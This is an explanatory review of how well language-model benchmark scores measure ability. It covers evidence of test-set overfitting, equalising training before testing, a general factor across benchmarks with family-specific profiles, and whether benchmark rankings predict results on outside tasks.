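GSM1k cost about $180,000 to make. Researchers can get unseen questions more cheaply by using ones that people publish anyway, provided they appear after the model is released.

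*MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested for overfitting by comparing models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 editions of the AIME, a mathematics competition. Because one year's exam can be harder than another's, it measured the models against human contestants. A model that matched the top 1% of people in one year should match the top 1% in the next. Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on the 2024 exam than this comparison would predict, and QwQ-Preview-32B, from the Qwen family, scored about 40 points higher. The excess was much smaller on the HMMT, a less famous competition, which is consistent with its questions appearing less often in training data.

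The AIME has only 30 questions a year, so each question is worth more than three points, and a ten-point excess for a single model could be chance. Even a new competition isn't always entirely new, since Balunovic and colleagues found problems similar to eight of the 2025 AIME questions already online. Later models may also have seen the questions. GPT-5, which led Balunovic and colleagues' table with 95% on the 2025 AIME, came out six months after the competition.

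Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-rebench*, collected recent bug reports and their fixes from public code repositories. They ran every model five times in the same simple scaffold, then compared results on tasks from March and April 2025 with those on SWE-bench Verified. All seven models compared did worse on the new tasks. The March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3 fell from 39.7% to 21.3%, Llama 3.3 70B from 18.1% to 11.2%, and Qwen2.5-72B from 11.3% to 9.3%.

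DeepSeek lost by far the most points, but it also had the highest old score. It kept 54% of that score, while Llama kept 62% and Qwen 82%. An earlier version of DeepSeek-V3 also kept 62%, so even this ratio doesn't clearly separate DeepSeek from Llama. The ranking of the seven models barely changed (Spearman's correlation is 0.93). The only swaps were between two DeepSeek models and between two Llama models, and both were within the noise.

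Badertdinov and colleagues say that overfitting might explain the drops, but flaws in the new tasks could also contribute. People had checked the tasks in SWE-bench Verified by hand, while software selected the new ones, and some of those may be impossible to solve from the description. Such tasks would lower every model's score, whether or not it had seen the old ones. Unlike GSM1k, the new set was not tested on people to show that it was as hard as the original.

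All seven models had openly available weights. GSM1k had found little overfitting in the leading closed models, but more recent work on coding is less reassuring. *BenchChecker* (2026) analysed 159 entries on the leaderboards of two bug-fixing benchmarks, all submitted by October 2025. It removed the tasks that each model had probably seen in training, rather than writing new ones. Closed models scored significantly lower on the tasks that remained. This could overstate the problem if the removed tasks were also easier. But OpenAI has also found direct evidence of exposure, according to *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), because every frontier model it tested could reproduce the fix or the wording of some SWE-bench Verified tasks.

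The strongest recent evidence against a named model family is therefore the AIME result for one experimental Qwen model. The coding results suggest that overfitting is widespread, but they don't reliably show which developers' models overfit most. None of these three comparisons includes a model released after 2025.

### Giving every model the same practice

A model can have an advantage on a benchmark without having seen any of its questions. If one developer trains its models on thousands of multiple-choice science questions and another doesn't, the first developer's models will do better on multiple-choice science tests. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task. They argue that it may explain why one model family seems better than another, though they don't consider it cheating.

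New questions can't remove this advantage, because they reward the same practice. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, try to equalise it instead. Many benchmarks come with a set of practice questions separate from the test. The procedure, for one model and one benchmark, is as follows:

1. Train the model on the practice questions, going through them five times. Do this separately at three learning rates, which control how much the model changes at each step.
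2. Score the resulting versions on a held-out set of practice questions, and keep the best.
3. Run that version on the real test.

They repeated this for 61 models and 24 benchmarks, which produced 1,464 specially trained models. The original models came from six families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Pythia, GPT-2 and Yi), and none had more than 14 billion parameters. For each pair of benchmarks, they then measured how well the two rankings of the models agreed.

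Kendall's tau averaged 0.52 across the 276 pairs of benchmarks without the extra training and 0.76 with it, and agreement improved for 274 pairs. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks put a typical pair of models in the same order 88% of the time, up from 76%. Tau between the two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, rose from 0.55 to 0.84. Much of the disagreement between benchmarks, even those supposed to test the same skill, therefore came from differences in the models' preparation.

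To check whether the extra training itself makes the models more alike, the three researchers ranked the models before that training by how well they predicted ordinary text written in 2025, after the models' release. For base models, which have had no training in following instructions, this ranking agreed well with the later benchmark rankings (0.78), so the extra training seems to have uncovered a difference that was already there. For instruction-tuned models, the kind most people use, the agreement was only 0.51.

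The team dropped five benchmarks because more than a fifth of the models gained nothing from practising on them, which may make the method look slightly better than it is. A larger problem is that many benchmarks have no practice questions, and some companies don't readily let outsiders train their models. The experiment included no GPT-4, Claude or Gemini model. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) avoids the need for practice questions by using reinforcement learning at test time. Its method, like the earlier one, brought the rankings on GSM8K and MathQA closer together.

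A company that plans to train a model on its own documents wants to know which model will perform best after that training, and train-before-test measures something close to that. For a company that will use a model as released, the 0.52 figure is more relevant, because differences in how developers prepared their models are part of what it is buying.

### Do rankings carry over better than scores?

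Moritz Hardt, a co-author of both papers on preparation, has written a book about benchmarks, which he calls "the mistake that made machine learning", according to Quanta Magazine. The paper on train-before-test sets out a view that could explain why this mistake was so productive. Small changes to the test data can change scores a lot, but rankings carry over much better, at least for older kinds of model. Researchers who kept whatever scored highest were therefore usually keeping the better method. Language models broke this pattern because their developers prepared them differently, and preparing them equally largely restores it.

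The image experiments support the first part of this. Models trained on the same images scored more than ten points lower on the rebuilt ImageNet test, but their ranking stayed the same.

GSM1k is a harder test of whether rankings hold, because its models came from many developers and had not been prepared in the same way. Even so, among the 28 models that scored above 70% on GSM8K with the standard prompt, the Spearman correlation between GSM8K and GSM1k scores is 0.95. Most changes in rank were small, although the specialised Mistral model fell from 12th to 20th and Gemini 1.5 Flash rose from 16th to 11th.

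Even with a correlation of 0.95, models with similar scores can swap ranks. The smaller instruction-tuned Llama 3 scored 3.3 points higher than Claude 3 Sonnet on GSM8K but 4.5 points lower on GSM1k. With the alternative prompt, it scored higher on both, but its lead shrank from 6.1 points to 1.4. A difference of a few points between families is enough to reverse such a comparison while barely changing the overall correlation.

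Rankings carry over less well when more than the sample of questions changes. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) compared two cybersecurity benchmarks that both test models on rating the severity of software vulnerabilities and identifying attackers. The benchmarks' rankings of the same ten models differed considerably, with a Kendall's tau of 0.29 for severity rating and 0.24 for attacker identification. Their rules for extracting and scoring answers were incompatible, which may account for much of the disagreement. The mix of subjects can also affect rankings. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) drew sets of 1,000 questions from one large pool, using four different mixes of subjects. The overall ranking stayed broadly the same, but some models changed places.

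Hardt's view therefore holds up well for models that have had the same preparation, and fairly well for unmodified models when only the questions are new. It is least reliable for models from different developers that perform similarly.

### What new questions leave unchanged

All of these experiments compare one benchmark with another. GSM1k kept GSM8K's answer-key grading, and SWE-rebench, like SWE-bench, accepts a repair if it passes the project's tests. Neither involves a user who asks follow-up questions or relies on the result.

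Results from MathArena suggest that grading can matter a lot. Most of its competitions ask only for a final answer, and on these Grok 4 averaged 90.4% against 79.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Balunovic and colleagues also gave both models the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, which require full proofs, and had human experts mark the proofs. Gemini scored 13.3 points out of 42 and Grok 5.0, partly because Grok often gave an answer with little explanation. Six problems are too few for a firm ranking, and they were harder as well as differently marked. Still, both sets of problems were new, and the models' order reversed between them.

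## What scores on many benchmarks have in common

A model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others, although Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped ranks when the competition problems required proofs. Epoch AI compared model rankings on many pairs of benchmarks and found a median Spearman correlation of 0.73. If one number could summarise all of a model's scores, families would differ only in their position on a single scale, and a rule that predicted benchmark results for a few families would work for the rest. A family whose scores differ from what that number predicts has its own profile, and might, for example, be better at coding than its overall level suggests.

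### From a table of scores to a general factor

The analysis starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. After standardising the scores, the analyst calculates the correlation between every pair of columns. In 1904 Spearman noticed that when people take a variety of mental tests these correlations are nearly always positive, and he proposed that a single trait, general intelligence, lay behind them. Factor analysis makes this idea precise by treating each score as a mixture:

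score on a benchmark = loading × general factor + remainder

The general factor has one value for each model. Each benchmark has a fixed loading, which measures how strongly its scores reflect the factor. The remainder covers noise and any ability that only that one benchmark tests. If two benchmarks have loadings of 0.9 and 0.8, the correlation between them should be 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Software finds the loadings that best reproduce all the observed correlations, and if one factor can't reproduce them well, the analyst adds more.

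Many studies use a simpler technique, principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most between models. Its percentages refer to all the variation in the table, while those from factor analysis often refer only to the variation that the benchmarks share, so figures from the two methods aren't directly comparable. A component's eigenvalue is the amount of variation it accounts for, counted in benchmarks' worth. If all p benchmarks in a table correlate with one another at r, the largest eigenvalue is

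1 + (p − 1)r

For twelve benchmarks with correlations of 0.79, the first component accounts for 9.7 of the 12 units of variance, or 81%. A dominant first component is therefore another way of describing high correlations, and it does not show what causes them.

Analysts need a rule for how many factors to keep, because even random numbers produce a few correlations by chance. The usual rule is parallel analysis. The analyst generates many tables of random numbers the same size as the real one, and keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue is larger than the corresponding eigenvalue in 95% of the random tables. Under an older rule, named after Henry Kaiser, the analyst keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, which often leaves more factors than parallel analysis does.

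Studies disagree on how many factors underlie benchmark scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a single factor that accounts for 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), the largest factor accounts for almost 70%, but parallel analysis allows up to three factors. Zhu cites earlier studies that found three factors among 29 models and eight among 60. The *ADELE technical blog* links such conflicts to sets of tests that don't cover the full range of relevant abilities. A large general factor appears in almost every analysis, but the number of smaller factors depends on the benchmarks and the rule used to count factors.

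### One leaderboard in July 2026

Zhu's analysis, the most thorough recent one of leading models, uses a snapshot of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard from 6 July 2026. Artificial Analysis runs every model itself in the same way, so differences in set-up should matter less than in a table compiled from developers' announcements. Of the 548 configurations, 421 had enough scores to be included, but the main results use only the 96 that had scores on all twelve benchmarks.

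Zhu calls four of the twelve benchmarks economic because they are meant to resemble paid work. These are GDPval (the benchmark of professional work mentioned earlier), a recent version of Terminal-Bench, and τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking, in which a model uses software tools to serve a simulated customer. The other eight cover academic knowledge, scientific coding, long documents and following instructions. If the economic benchmarks measured something that exam-style tests miss, they would probably form a separate factor.

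Parallel analysis kept only one factor. Its eigenvalue was 9.53, above the threshold of 1.79 from random data, while the next factor's was 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57. A single factor accounts for all the shared variation by definition, so Zhu extracted three factors to measure the first one's share, which was 74.5%. This share depended on choices in the analysis, rising to 94.5% when Zhu used ranks instead of scores and to 90.2% with one configuration per model.

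This factor is closely tied to time, and a curve fitted to release dates accounts for about half of the differences between models on it (R² = 0.505). Zhu predicted each configuration's score on every benchmark from its release date, subtracted the predictions, and analysed what was left. The first factor's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, a drop of 14.9 points. The estimate is very rough because it rests on only 96 configurations, and its 95% interval runs from a rise of 5.3 points to a drop of 32.7. With one configuration per model, the drop was 24.1 points.

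Adjusting for date also removes real progress, since newer models are better partly because developers have learned to build better ones. Whether to adjust depends on the decision. The general upward trend is useful to someone deciding whether to replace a two-year-old model, but not to a buyer choosing between models released in the same month, for whom the benchmarks agree less than the headline figure suggests.

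The economic benchmarks did not form a separate factor, before or after the adjustment. When Zhu extracted three factors from the date-adjusted scores anyway, all four economic benchmarks loaded mainly on the same one, with loadings from 0.50 to 1.01. But Terminal-Bench Hard (0.82), which Zhu had classed as scientific coding, and AA-Omniscience (0.69), a test of factual knowledge that penalises made-up answers, also loaded mainly on that factor. Both loaded more strongly than two of the economic benchmarks, τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking, so even this exploratory factor is hard to describe as economic.

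### Predicting one benchmark from the others

A benchmark can measure something that a general score misses even if it doesn't form its own factor. Zhu tested for this by hiding one economic benchmark at a time and predicting its scores from the other eleven. Zhu divided the 96 configurations into five groups, fitted the prediction on four and checked it on the fifth, repeating this until each group had been checked. The factors were recalculated each time without the group being checked, to keep information about the hidden scores out of the prediction.

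The table gives the average results for the four economic benchmarks, with errors in standard deviations.

| Information used for the prediction | Typical error (RMSE) | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Release timing and model size | 0.741 | 0.459 |
| Average of the other eleven benchmarks | 0.474 | 0.771 |
| First factor only | 0.950 | 0.110 |
| Three factors | 0.433 | 0.808 |
| Three factors plus facts about the model, such as its size | 0.438 | 0.800 |

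A plain average explains 77% of the variation in the economic scores. Three factors do slightly better, lowering the mean squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), but the first factor alone does much worse than the average. This may be because, as Zhu notes, the data determine its direction only weakly. If so, the average is a better measure of general ability than the factor meant to represent it.

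Three factors have a small advantage only with the two linear methods, which add up the inputs with fixed weights. With random forests and gradient boosting, which combine many decision trees, using three factors made predictions worse on all four benchmarks, raising the mean squared error by 0.23 and 0.18 respectively. Zhu gives more weight to the linear methods because they had smaller errors overall. That is reasonable with so few configurations, since decision trees usually need more data, but the case for extra factors is still fairly weak. The gain from three factors was also larger for the eight other benchmarks (0.048 on average) than for the economic ones, so whatever the average misses isn't specific to economic tasks.

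The 77% figure probably overstates how well exam-style tests alone would predict economic scores. Zhu hid only one economic benchmark at a time, so the predictions for τ³-Banking drew on τ²-Bench, a benchmark from the same series, and those for the newer Terminal-Bench drew on Terminal-Bench Hard. Hiding all four economic benchmarks together would be a stricter test, which Zhu acknowledges remains to be done.

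Neither the main results nor the appendices split the models by developer. The five groups also ignore developer, so the method could predict one Claude model using several others. The closest thing to a family result is a list of the largest errors for GDPval. Grok 4.3 and Qwen3.6 27B, both with reasoning switched off, did better than predicted, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Llama 4 Maverick did worse. These four models come from four different developers, so they can't show a pattern within a family. A leave-one-family-out test would take little extra work, because Zhu has published the code and the snapshot lists each model's developer.

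### Size, date and shared training data

Scores might rise together because newer models are larger. Developers of leading models rarely publish their size, but most open models, whose weights anyone can download, have a known size. Ryan Kearns used these known sizes in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. He compared the scores of 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public table of open models, on 19 parts of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning puzzles and language tasks.

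The average correlation between the parts was 0.64. Kearns then fitted a curve predicting each part's scores from the number of parameters, subtracted the predictions and correlated what was left. The average correlation fell to 0.48. Size therefore explains some of the agreement, but among models of the same size, those that do well on one part still tend to do well on others.

Zhu goes further and argues that the general factor is a proxy for model size. In an ordinary factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the shared variation. His preferred version includes model size and applies a logistic transformation to the scores, which stretches out differences near the top and bottom of the scale. The largest factor then accounted for only 41%. It also accounted for 41% with the transformation but without model size, so the drop came from the transformation, and adding size made almost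 no difference. Zhu at first attributed the drop to size and used it to set a 15-point threshold for the effect of release date. An appendix corrects this, but he left the threshold in place, so it means little that the effect missed it by a tenth of a point.

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Cartography* that many entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard are modified copies or mergers of a few base models, which skews results towards the most copied families. They analysed answers to individual questions from more than 4,000 of the entries. A general factor combined with a separate factor for each benchmark predicted held-out answers at least as well as any other structure they tried, and somewhat better than a general factor alone. A model's contributor accounted for about 9% of the variation, more than its architecture did. The contributor category mixes training differences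 with other factors, such as missing documentation, so it is only a rough guide to the effect of a developer's methods.

Scores may also correlate across benchmarks because developers train their models on similar data. Krakauer (2026) notes in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that most language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and that developers work to improve scores on the same well-known benchmarks. Humans don't develop this way, so a general factor in AI scores could resemble human general intelligence but have quite different causes.

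Krakauer also found that, on four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variation among models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64% among those from September 2024 onwards, when models that reason at length before answering arrived. A weaker general factor would matter to anyone who relies on a single index, but the first figure comes from eight models and the second from four, far too few to establish a trend. As with rank agreement, the range of models also matters. Epoch AI gives the example of a benchmark whose results run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, models so far apart in ability that nearly any test would put them in the same order.

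### Families on a shared scale

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, made the general factor into a tool for prediction across families. Researchers had long known that performance improves predictably with the computing power used in training. These scaling laws worked within a family, but two families could get very different results from the same amount of computing. Ruan and colleagues proposed two steps:

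capability = a × log(training compute) + b

result on a task = S-shaped function of capability

The numbers a and b differ between families because some developers get more out of their computing power. The second step is the same for every family, so once a model's capabilities are known, its family should make no further difference. In the earlier terms, there should be no interaction between family and task.

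Ruan and colleagues represented capability with three numbers, which they obtained by principal component analysis of standard benchmark scores for 77 models in 21 families. The first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation and the three together for about 97%. Within each family they examined, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute (R² above 0.9). Predicting performance on other tasks from these components requires only benchmark scores, so the method also works for models whose developers keep their training compute secret. The team used it to predict GPT-4's results on two agent benchmarks from those of weaker models.

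Ruan and colleagues tested their prediction on stronger models than those they fitted it to. In the main set-up, they fitted it to 47 models trained with no more compute than the smallest Llama 2, and checked it on 30 trained with more. They also published predictions in May 2024 and later checked them against 20 newer models. These are good tests of whether a trend continues, but weaker evidence about a new developer's models, because the smallest Llama 2 could help to predict the largest. Testing the assumption that family makes no difference in the second step would require leaving whole families out of the fit.

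Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, reduced capability to a single number so that they could compare models tested on different benchmarks. They collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which fills only about a fifth of the possible combinations. Their formula is

score = σ(slope × (capability of the model − difficulty of the benchmark))

where σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. On their scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 at high effort has 2.65. On an imaginary benchmark with difficulty 2 and slope 3, GPT-4 would score about 23% and GPT-5 about 88%. The computer estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, so two models with no benchmark in common can be placed on one scale as long as other models link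 them. Epoch AI uses the same method for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which it updates with new results.

The single number fits well, explaining an average of 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 scores. This is an easier test than Zhu's, because the same scores had helped to set the scale. The largest errors are more informative about families. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repairs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than its capability predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that the two developers have different priorities. Some of their scores came from outside sources that used different scaffolds for different models, which could also produce such errors.

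### What sets Claude models apart

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines these departures with a principal component analysis of largely the same data. The first component accounts for about half of the variation, below the 79% in Zhu's table, perhaps because the benchmarks are more varied and include video, spatial reasoning and computer games. This component gives every leading benchmark a similar positive weight, so it works as a general score.

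The second component gives positive weights to benchmarks of long tasks on a computer. It gives negative weights to benchmarks of understanding video and predicting how objects in images will move, and to the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. The component was named "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models, including two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4. The five lowest were all OpenAI models, including GPT-5 and three versions of GPT-4o, so the component could just as well be described as a contrast between Anthropic and OpenAI.

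This component is only borderline significant by parallel analysis. Many scores were missing, and Epoch filled each gap with an average from the five most similar models. Where those models belonged to the same family, this could have made the family look more uniform than it is.

Later results suggest that the pattern is real, at least for coding. In *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), Epoch AI calculated a separate index for each subject. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, a model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155 does as well on mathematics as expected of a model with a general index of 160. Most generations of Claude, including recent ones, scored higher on software engineering than their general index would suggest. They scored lower than it would suggest on mathematics, but the difference had shrunk to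 less than a point for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

This is the clearest evidence so far that families differ in more than their general level. It contradicts the simplest version of a shared scale, in which a buyer could use one index to rank models for any purpose. For programming, the index will underrate most Claude models. Because the error goes in the same direction for a whole family, a buyer can correct for it once enough of the family's models have results, but can't do so for a new developer's first model. The mathematics results also show that a correction can go out of date, since a developer can work on a weakness.

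Family profiles also give some evidence about why the general factor exists. Epoch AI describes two possible explanations. A single underlying ability may govern performance on very different tasks, so that whatever improves it improves everything. Or models may have many separate abilities, and developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Either would make every score rise together. Epoch takes the Claude profile as slight evidence for separate abilities, since Anthropic's attention to coding had not made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

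If benchmark scores reflect a single underlying ability, a model that improves on benchmarks should also improve at work that no benchmark covers, but if they reflect many separate abilities, it will improve at that work only if its developer has trained it on something similar.

### Omissions that benchmarks share

High correlations between benchmarks are evidence about benchmarks. Suppose that success on some real task depends in equal parts on the general factor and on a skill that no benchmark tests, such as noticing that a request is ambiguous and asking what the user meant. If the skill is unrelated to the general factor, and both vary equally between models, the correlation between the general factor and success on the task is

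1 / √(1² + 1²) = 0.71

This holds even if every benchmark agrees perfectly with every other. If the skill counts for twice as much as the general factor, the correlation falls to 0.45. More benchmarks of the same kind would make the estimate of the general factor more precise but wouldn't raise either figure. If one family is better than the rest at asking such questions, a general index will underrate all its models on this task, and the table of scores won't show it.

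Current benchmarks share some omissions. Ho and colleagues warn that their 38 benchmarks lean towards mathematics and reasoning, often lack realism and fall far short of covering economically useful work. Zhu's economic benchmarks are closer to paid work, but they come from the same leaderboard, and the customers in τ²-Bench are simulated. Zhu therefore limits the findings to relations between scores and leaves open whether those scores predict professional work.

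Psychologists had the same problem with intelligence tests, whose scores could have correlated with one another without predicting anything else. They take the human general factor seriously partly because, as Krakauer notes, it strongly predicts job performance and educational attainment. They could only learn this by comparing test scores with people's results at work and in education.

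## Whether benchmark scores predict results on outside tasks

Researchers who test whether a benchmark predicts an outside measure should choose that measure in advance and say what result would count as failure, because almost any pattern of correlations can look encouraging afterwards. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) compared its own benchmark, which tests how well models learn how an unfamiliar environment works, with public leaderboards. The Spearman correlation was 0.89 with SWE-bench Verified and 0.26 with the 2025 AIME. The paper takes the high correlation as a sign that the skill carries over to software engineering, and the low one as a sign that competition mathematics needs other skills. Both interpretations are plausible, but it is hard to say what result would have counted against the benchmark.

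### Common sense as a test case

Gevers and Daelemans tested 23 open models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on four well-known commonsense benchmarks. WinoGrande tests whether a model can tell what an ambiguous word refers to, HellaSwag how an everyday scene continues, Social IQA how people will react, and Physical IQA how to use everyday objects. Each also has a reworked version that omits or paraphrases some of the original questions. Three control benchmarks served as proxies for general ability: BLiMP (grammar), part of MMLU-Redux (mathematics and logic) and GPQA Diamond. They chose eight outside tasks in advance, all of which should need common sense because the text leaves something important unsaid. Unusually, they also checked their predictions on whole model families left out of the fit.

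For each question, Gevers and Daelemans calculated the probability a model assigned to each answer option and counted the most probable one as its answer, so the models didn't write any answers. This method treats every model alike, but it removes many of the differences between a test and real use.

Three of the four reworked benchmarks ranked the models much as the originals did, and none was reliably better at predicting the outside tasks. WinoWhat, a paraphrased version of WinoGrande, ranked the models differently and was a worse predictor. Its correlation with a task about false beliefs was 0.35, compared with 0.88 for the original. Better questions may still be worth having for other reasons.

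Benchmark rankings predicted task rankings poorly. Averaged over the eight tasks, the Spearman correlation ranged from 0.25 for WinoWhat to 0.38 for Physical IQA. A model's benchmark and task ranks differed by about six places on average, compared with 7.7 for two random orderings of 23 models. The average Jaccard score for the top three models was between 0.10 and 0.25, compared with 0.08 for random lists, so a shortlist based on one of these benchmarks would have been a little better than a random one.

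Correlations varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. On a task about implied meanings, some correlations were significantly negative, so models that scored higher on those common-sense benchmarks tended to do worse. A benchmark's name was a poor guide to which tasks it would predict. Overall, benchmarks correlated less with tasks on the same theme, such as social reasoning, than with tasks on different themes.

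### Why a benchmark can fail one check and pass another

Some of the correlations could reflect only the models' general ability. To check, Gevers and Daelemans took the models' ranks on each benchmark and task, subtracted the part explained by size, family and control scores, and correlated what was left. After they corrected for the number of tests, none of the resulting correlations was statistically significant.

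They also ran a leave-one-family-out test, first predicting from size and control scores alone, then adding commonsense scores. The table shows the best results with commonsense scores. Macro-F1 is an alternative to accuracy that gives each answer category equal weight, so a model can't do well by always choosing the most common answer.

| Outside task | What the model has to work out | Questions (approx.) | R², accuracy | R², macro-F1 |
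|---|---|---|---|---|
| False Beliefs | What someone with outdated information believes | 192 | 0.483 | 0.271 |
| TRIP | Whether a sequence of everyday actions is physically possible | 100 | 0.451 | 0.397 |
| Presupposition | What a sentence takes for granted | 201 | 0.242 | 0.077 |
| Implicature | What a sentence implies without stating it | 121 | not above 0 | above 0 |
| Indirect Requests | Whether a remark is really a request | 64 | not above 0 | above 0 |
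| TimeDial | Which time expression fits a dialogue | 60 | above 0 | not meaningful |
| CEI | What a speaker feels | 31 | below 0 | below 0 |
| SARC7 | What kind of sarcasm a remark contains | 100 | below 0 | below 0 |

Commonsense scores clearly helped to predict results on False Beliefs and TRIP in unseen families, although no correlation had survived the controls. Both can be true because the two tests make different comparisons. Controlling for family removes the average differences between families, so the correlation tests whether, for example, a Qwen model with an unusually high commonsense score for its size also does unusually well on the task. The leave-one-family-out test keeps the differences between families, and these alone can be enough for its predictions to succeed.

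Suppose all the models in one family score about 50% on a commonsense benchmark and 40% on an outside task, while those in another score about 70% and 60%, with only random variation within each family. Subtracting each family's average leaves only noise, so the correlation between the remaining scores is about zero. But if a third family scores 60% on the benchmark, 50% is a sensible guess for its task score, so the benchmark is still useful to someone considering that family.

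The controlled correlations also had little chance of reaching significance with only 23 models. The correlation between HellaSwag and TRIP, for example, remained large but was not significant. The lack of a significant result is therefore only weak evidence that commonsense benchmarks add nothing beyond general ability.

The large improvement for False Beliefs partly reflects a weak baseline. Adding commonsense scores raised R² by 0.766 to 0.483, so size and control scores alone gave −0.283, which is worse than guessing the average. Model size may partly explain this. OPT-66B is almost as large as Llama 3.3 70B but belongs to a family from 2022, so a rule learned from newer families could greatly overestimate its performance. For TRIP, the controls alone gave an R² of 0.040, about as good as guessing the average.

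The final R² is more informative than the improvement. An R² of 0.483 means that the typical error is about 28% smaller than it would be from guessing the average. This figure is slightly optimistic because it is the best of three results, from the original benchmarks, the reworked ones and both together. There are also only six families to leave out, and Gevers and Daelemans treat the results as descriptive. Two of the families, OPT and Pythia, are older base models, while the other four were trained to follow instructions. The benchmark scores may mainly reflect the difference between these two groups, which would be little help in choosing between two current families.

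### Tests built to resemble the criterion

A benchmark should be more likely to predict performance at work if its questions resemble that work. In *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026) built a test for each of 43 occupations and examined whether the scores predicted results on GDPval, whose tasks come from people who do those jobs. GPT-5-mini wrote the questions by playing a worker who sends a chatbot a request that would save time. GPT-5.2 then checked that someone in that job could plausibly need each request and that a chatbot could answer it. Ten models answered 50 requests for each occupation, and a language model judged whether each response was better or worse than one from o3-mini.

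Across ten models, the Spearman correlation between results on these tests and on GDPval for the same occupation averaged 0.67. That is barely above the 0.65 needed for a single occupation's correlation to be significant at the 5% level. The 43 correlations also aren't independent, because they all involve the same ten models.

A correlation of 0.67 is still fairly high by the standards of the field. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* compared its results on a set of benchmarks with those from HELM, a public collection of results obtained with different prompts. For ten benchmarks, the two rankings of models had an average correlation of 0.74. For four others, where models had to produce an answer that exactly matched a label, it was 0.25. If running the same benchmark with different prompts gives a correlation of only 0.74, two separate tests are unlikely to have one much higher than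 0.67.

But the agreement may reflect general ability rather than occupational content, because Wan and colleagues found that models ranked similarly across different kinds of work. A test of general ability might have predicted GDPval just as well, so they compared their tests with general capability benchmarks. Their tests had an equal or higher correlation with GDPval in most cases, but only seven of nine results were statistically significant. This is some evidence that the occupational content helps, but it doesn't measure incremental validity directly, because the comparison didn't combine the two kinds of test in one prediction.

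The judge is another possible weakness. Wan and colleagues also built tests from real people's requests to chatbots, covering 143 kinds of work activity. A single model clearly led in 37 of these activities, and in 35 of them that model was gpt-oss-120b, although the other models included o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It may have been the best at these requests, but its style may also have raised the scores the judge gave it.

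Five of the ten models came from OpenAI, three from Google, and one each from Meta and DeepSeek. The results are therefore little evidence of how well the tests would predict the performance of a new developer's models.

### A strategy game and real forecasts

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CIVWORLDBENCH*, checked a benchmark based on Freeciv, an open-source strategy game, against how well models forecast real events. Nobody has to write an answer key for this criterion. In the benchmark, a model reads reports about a game between computer-controlled civilisations. It then predicts what will happen next, infers hidden facts such as which civilisation is most aggressive, and estimates what would change if, for example, somebody destroyed a city. Li and colleagues combined the results into a single score and compared it with four real-world forecasting leaderboards, two of which come from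 the same organisation and overlap.

The table gives Pearson correlations with each leaderboard. The last three columns include only models that also had a score on Artificial Analysis's general index.

| Forecasting leaderboard | Models | CivWorldBench | Models with a general index score | CivWorldBench, these models | General index, these models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench Tournament | 4 | 0.86 to 0.88 | 4 | 0.86 to 0.88 | 0.99 |
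| ForecastBench Preliminary | 5 | 0.93 | 4 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Metaculus FutureEval | 5 | 0.95 | 5 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Prophet Arena | 6 | 0.79 | 3 | 0.51 | −0.65 |

The correlations of 0.79 to 0.95 are high, but each is based on only four to six models. The five models on FutureEval fall into two groups. Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 do well on both measures, while Nemotron 3 Ultra and gpt-oss-120b do badly on both. Almost any reasonable test would separate these groups, and one wide gap is enough to produce a correlation close to 1.

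When one model is removed from the ForecastBench Tournament comparison, the correlation ranges from 0.46 to 1.00, depending on which model it is. A permutation test counts how often shuffled scores would correlate as strongly. With only four models, its p-value can't fall below 0.083, however well the measures agree. Li and colleagues therefore also pooled the four leaderboards and found a correlation of 0.73 across ten different models (p = 0.009), so the association is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

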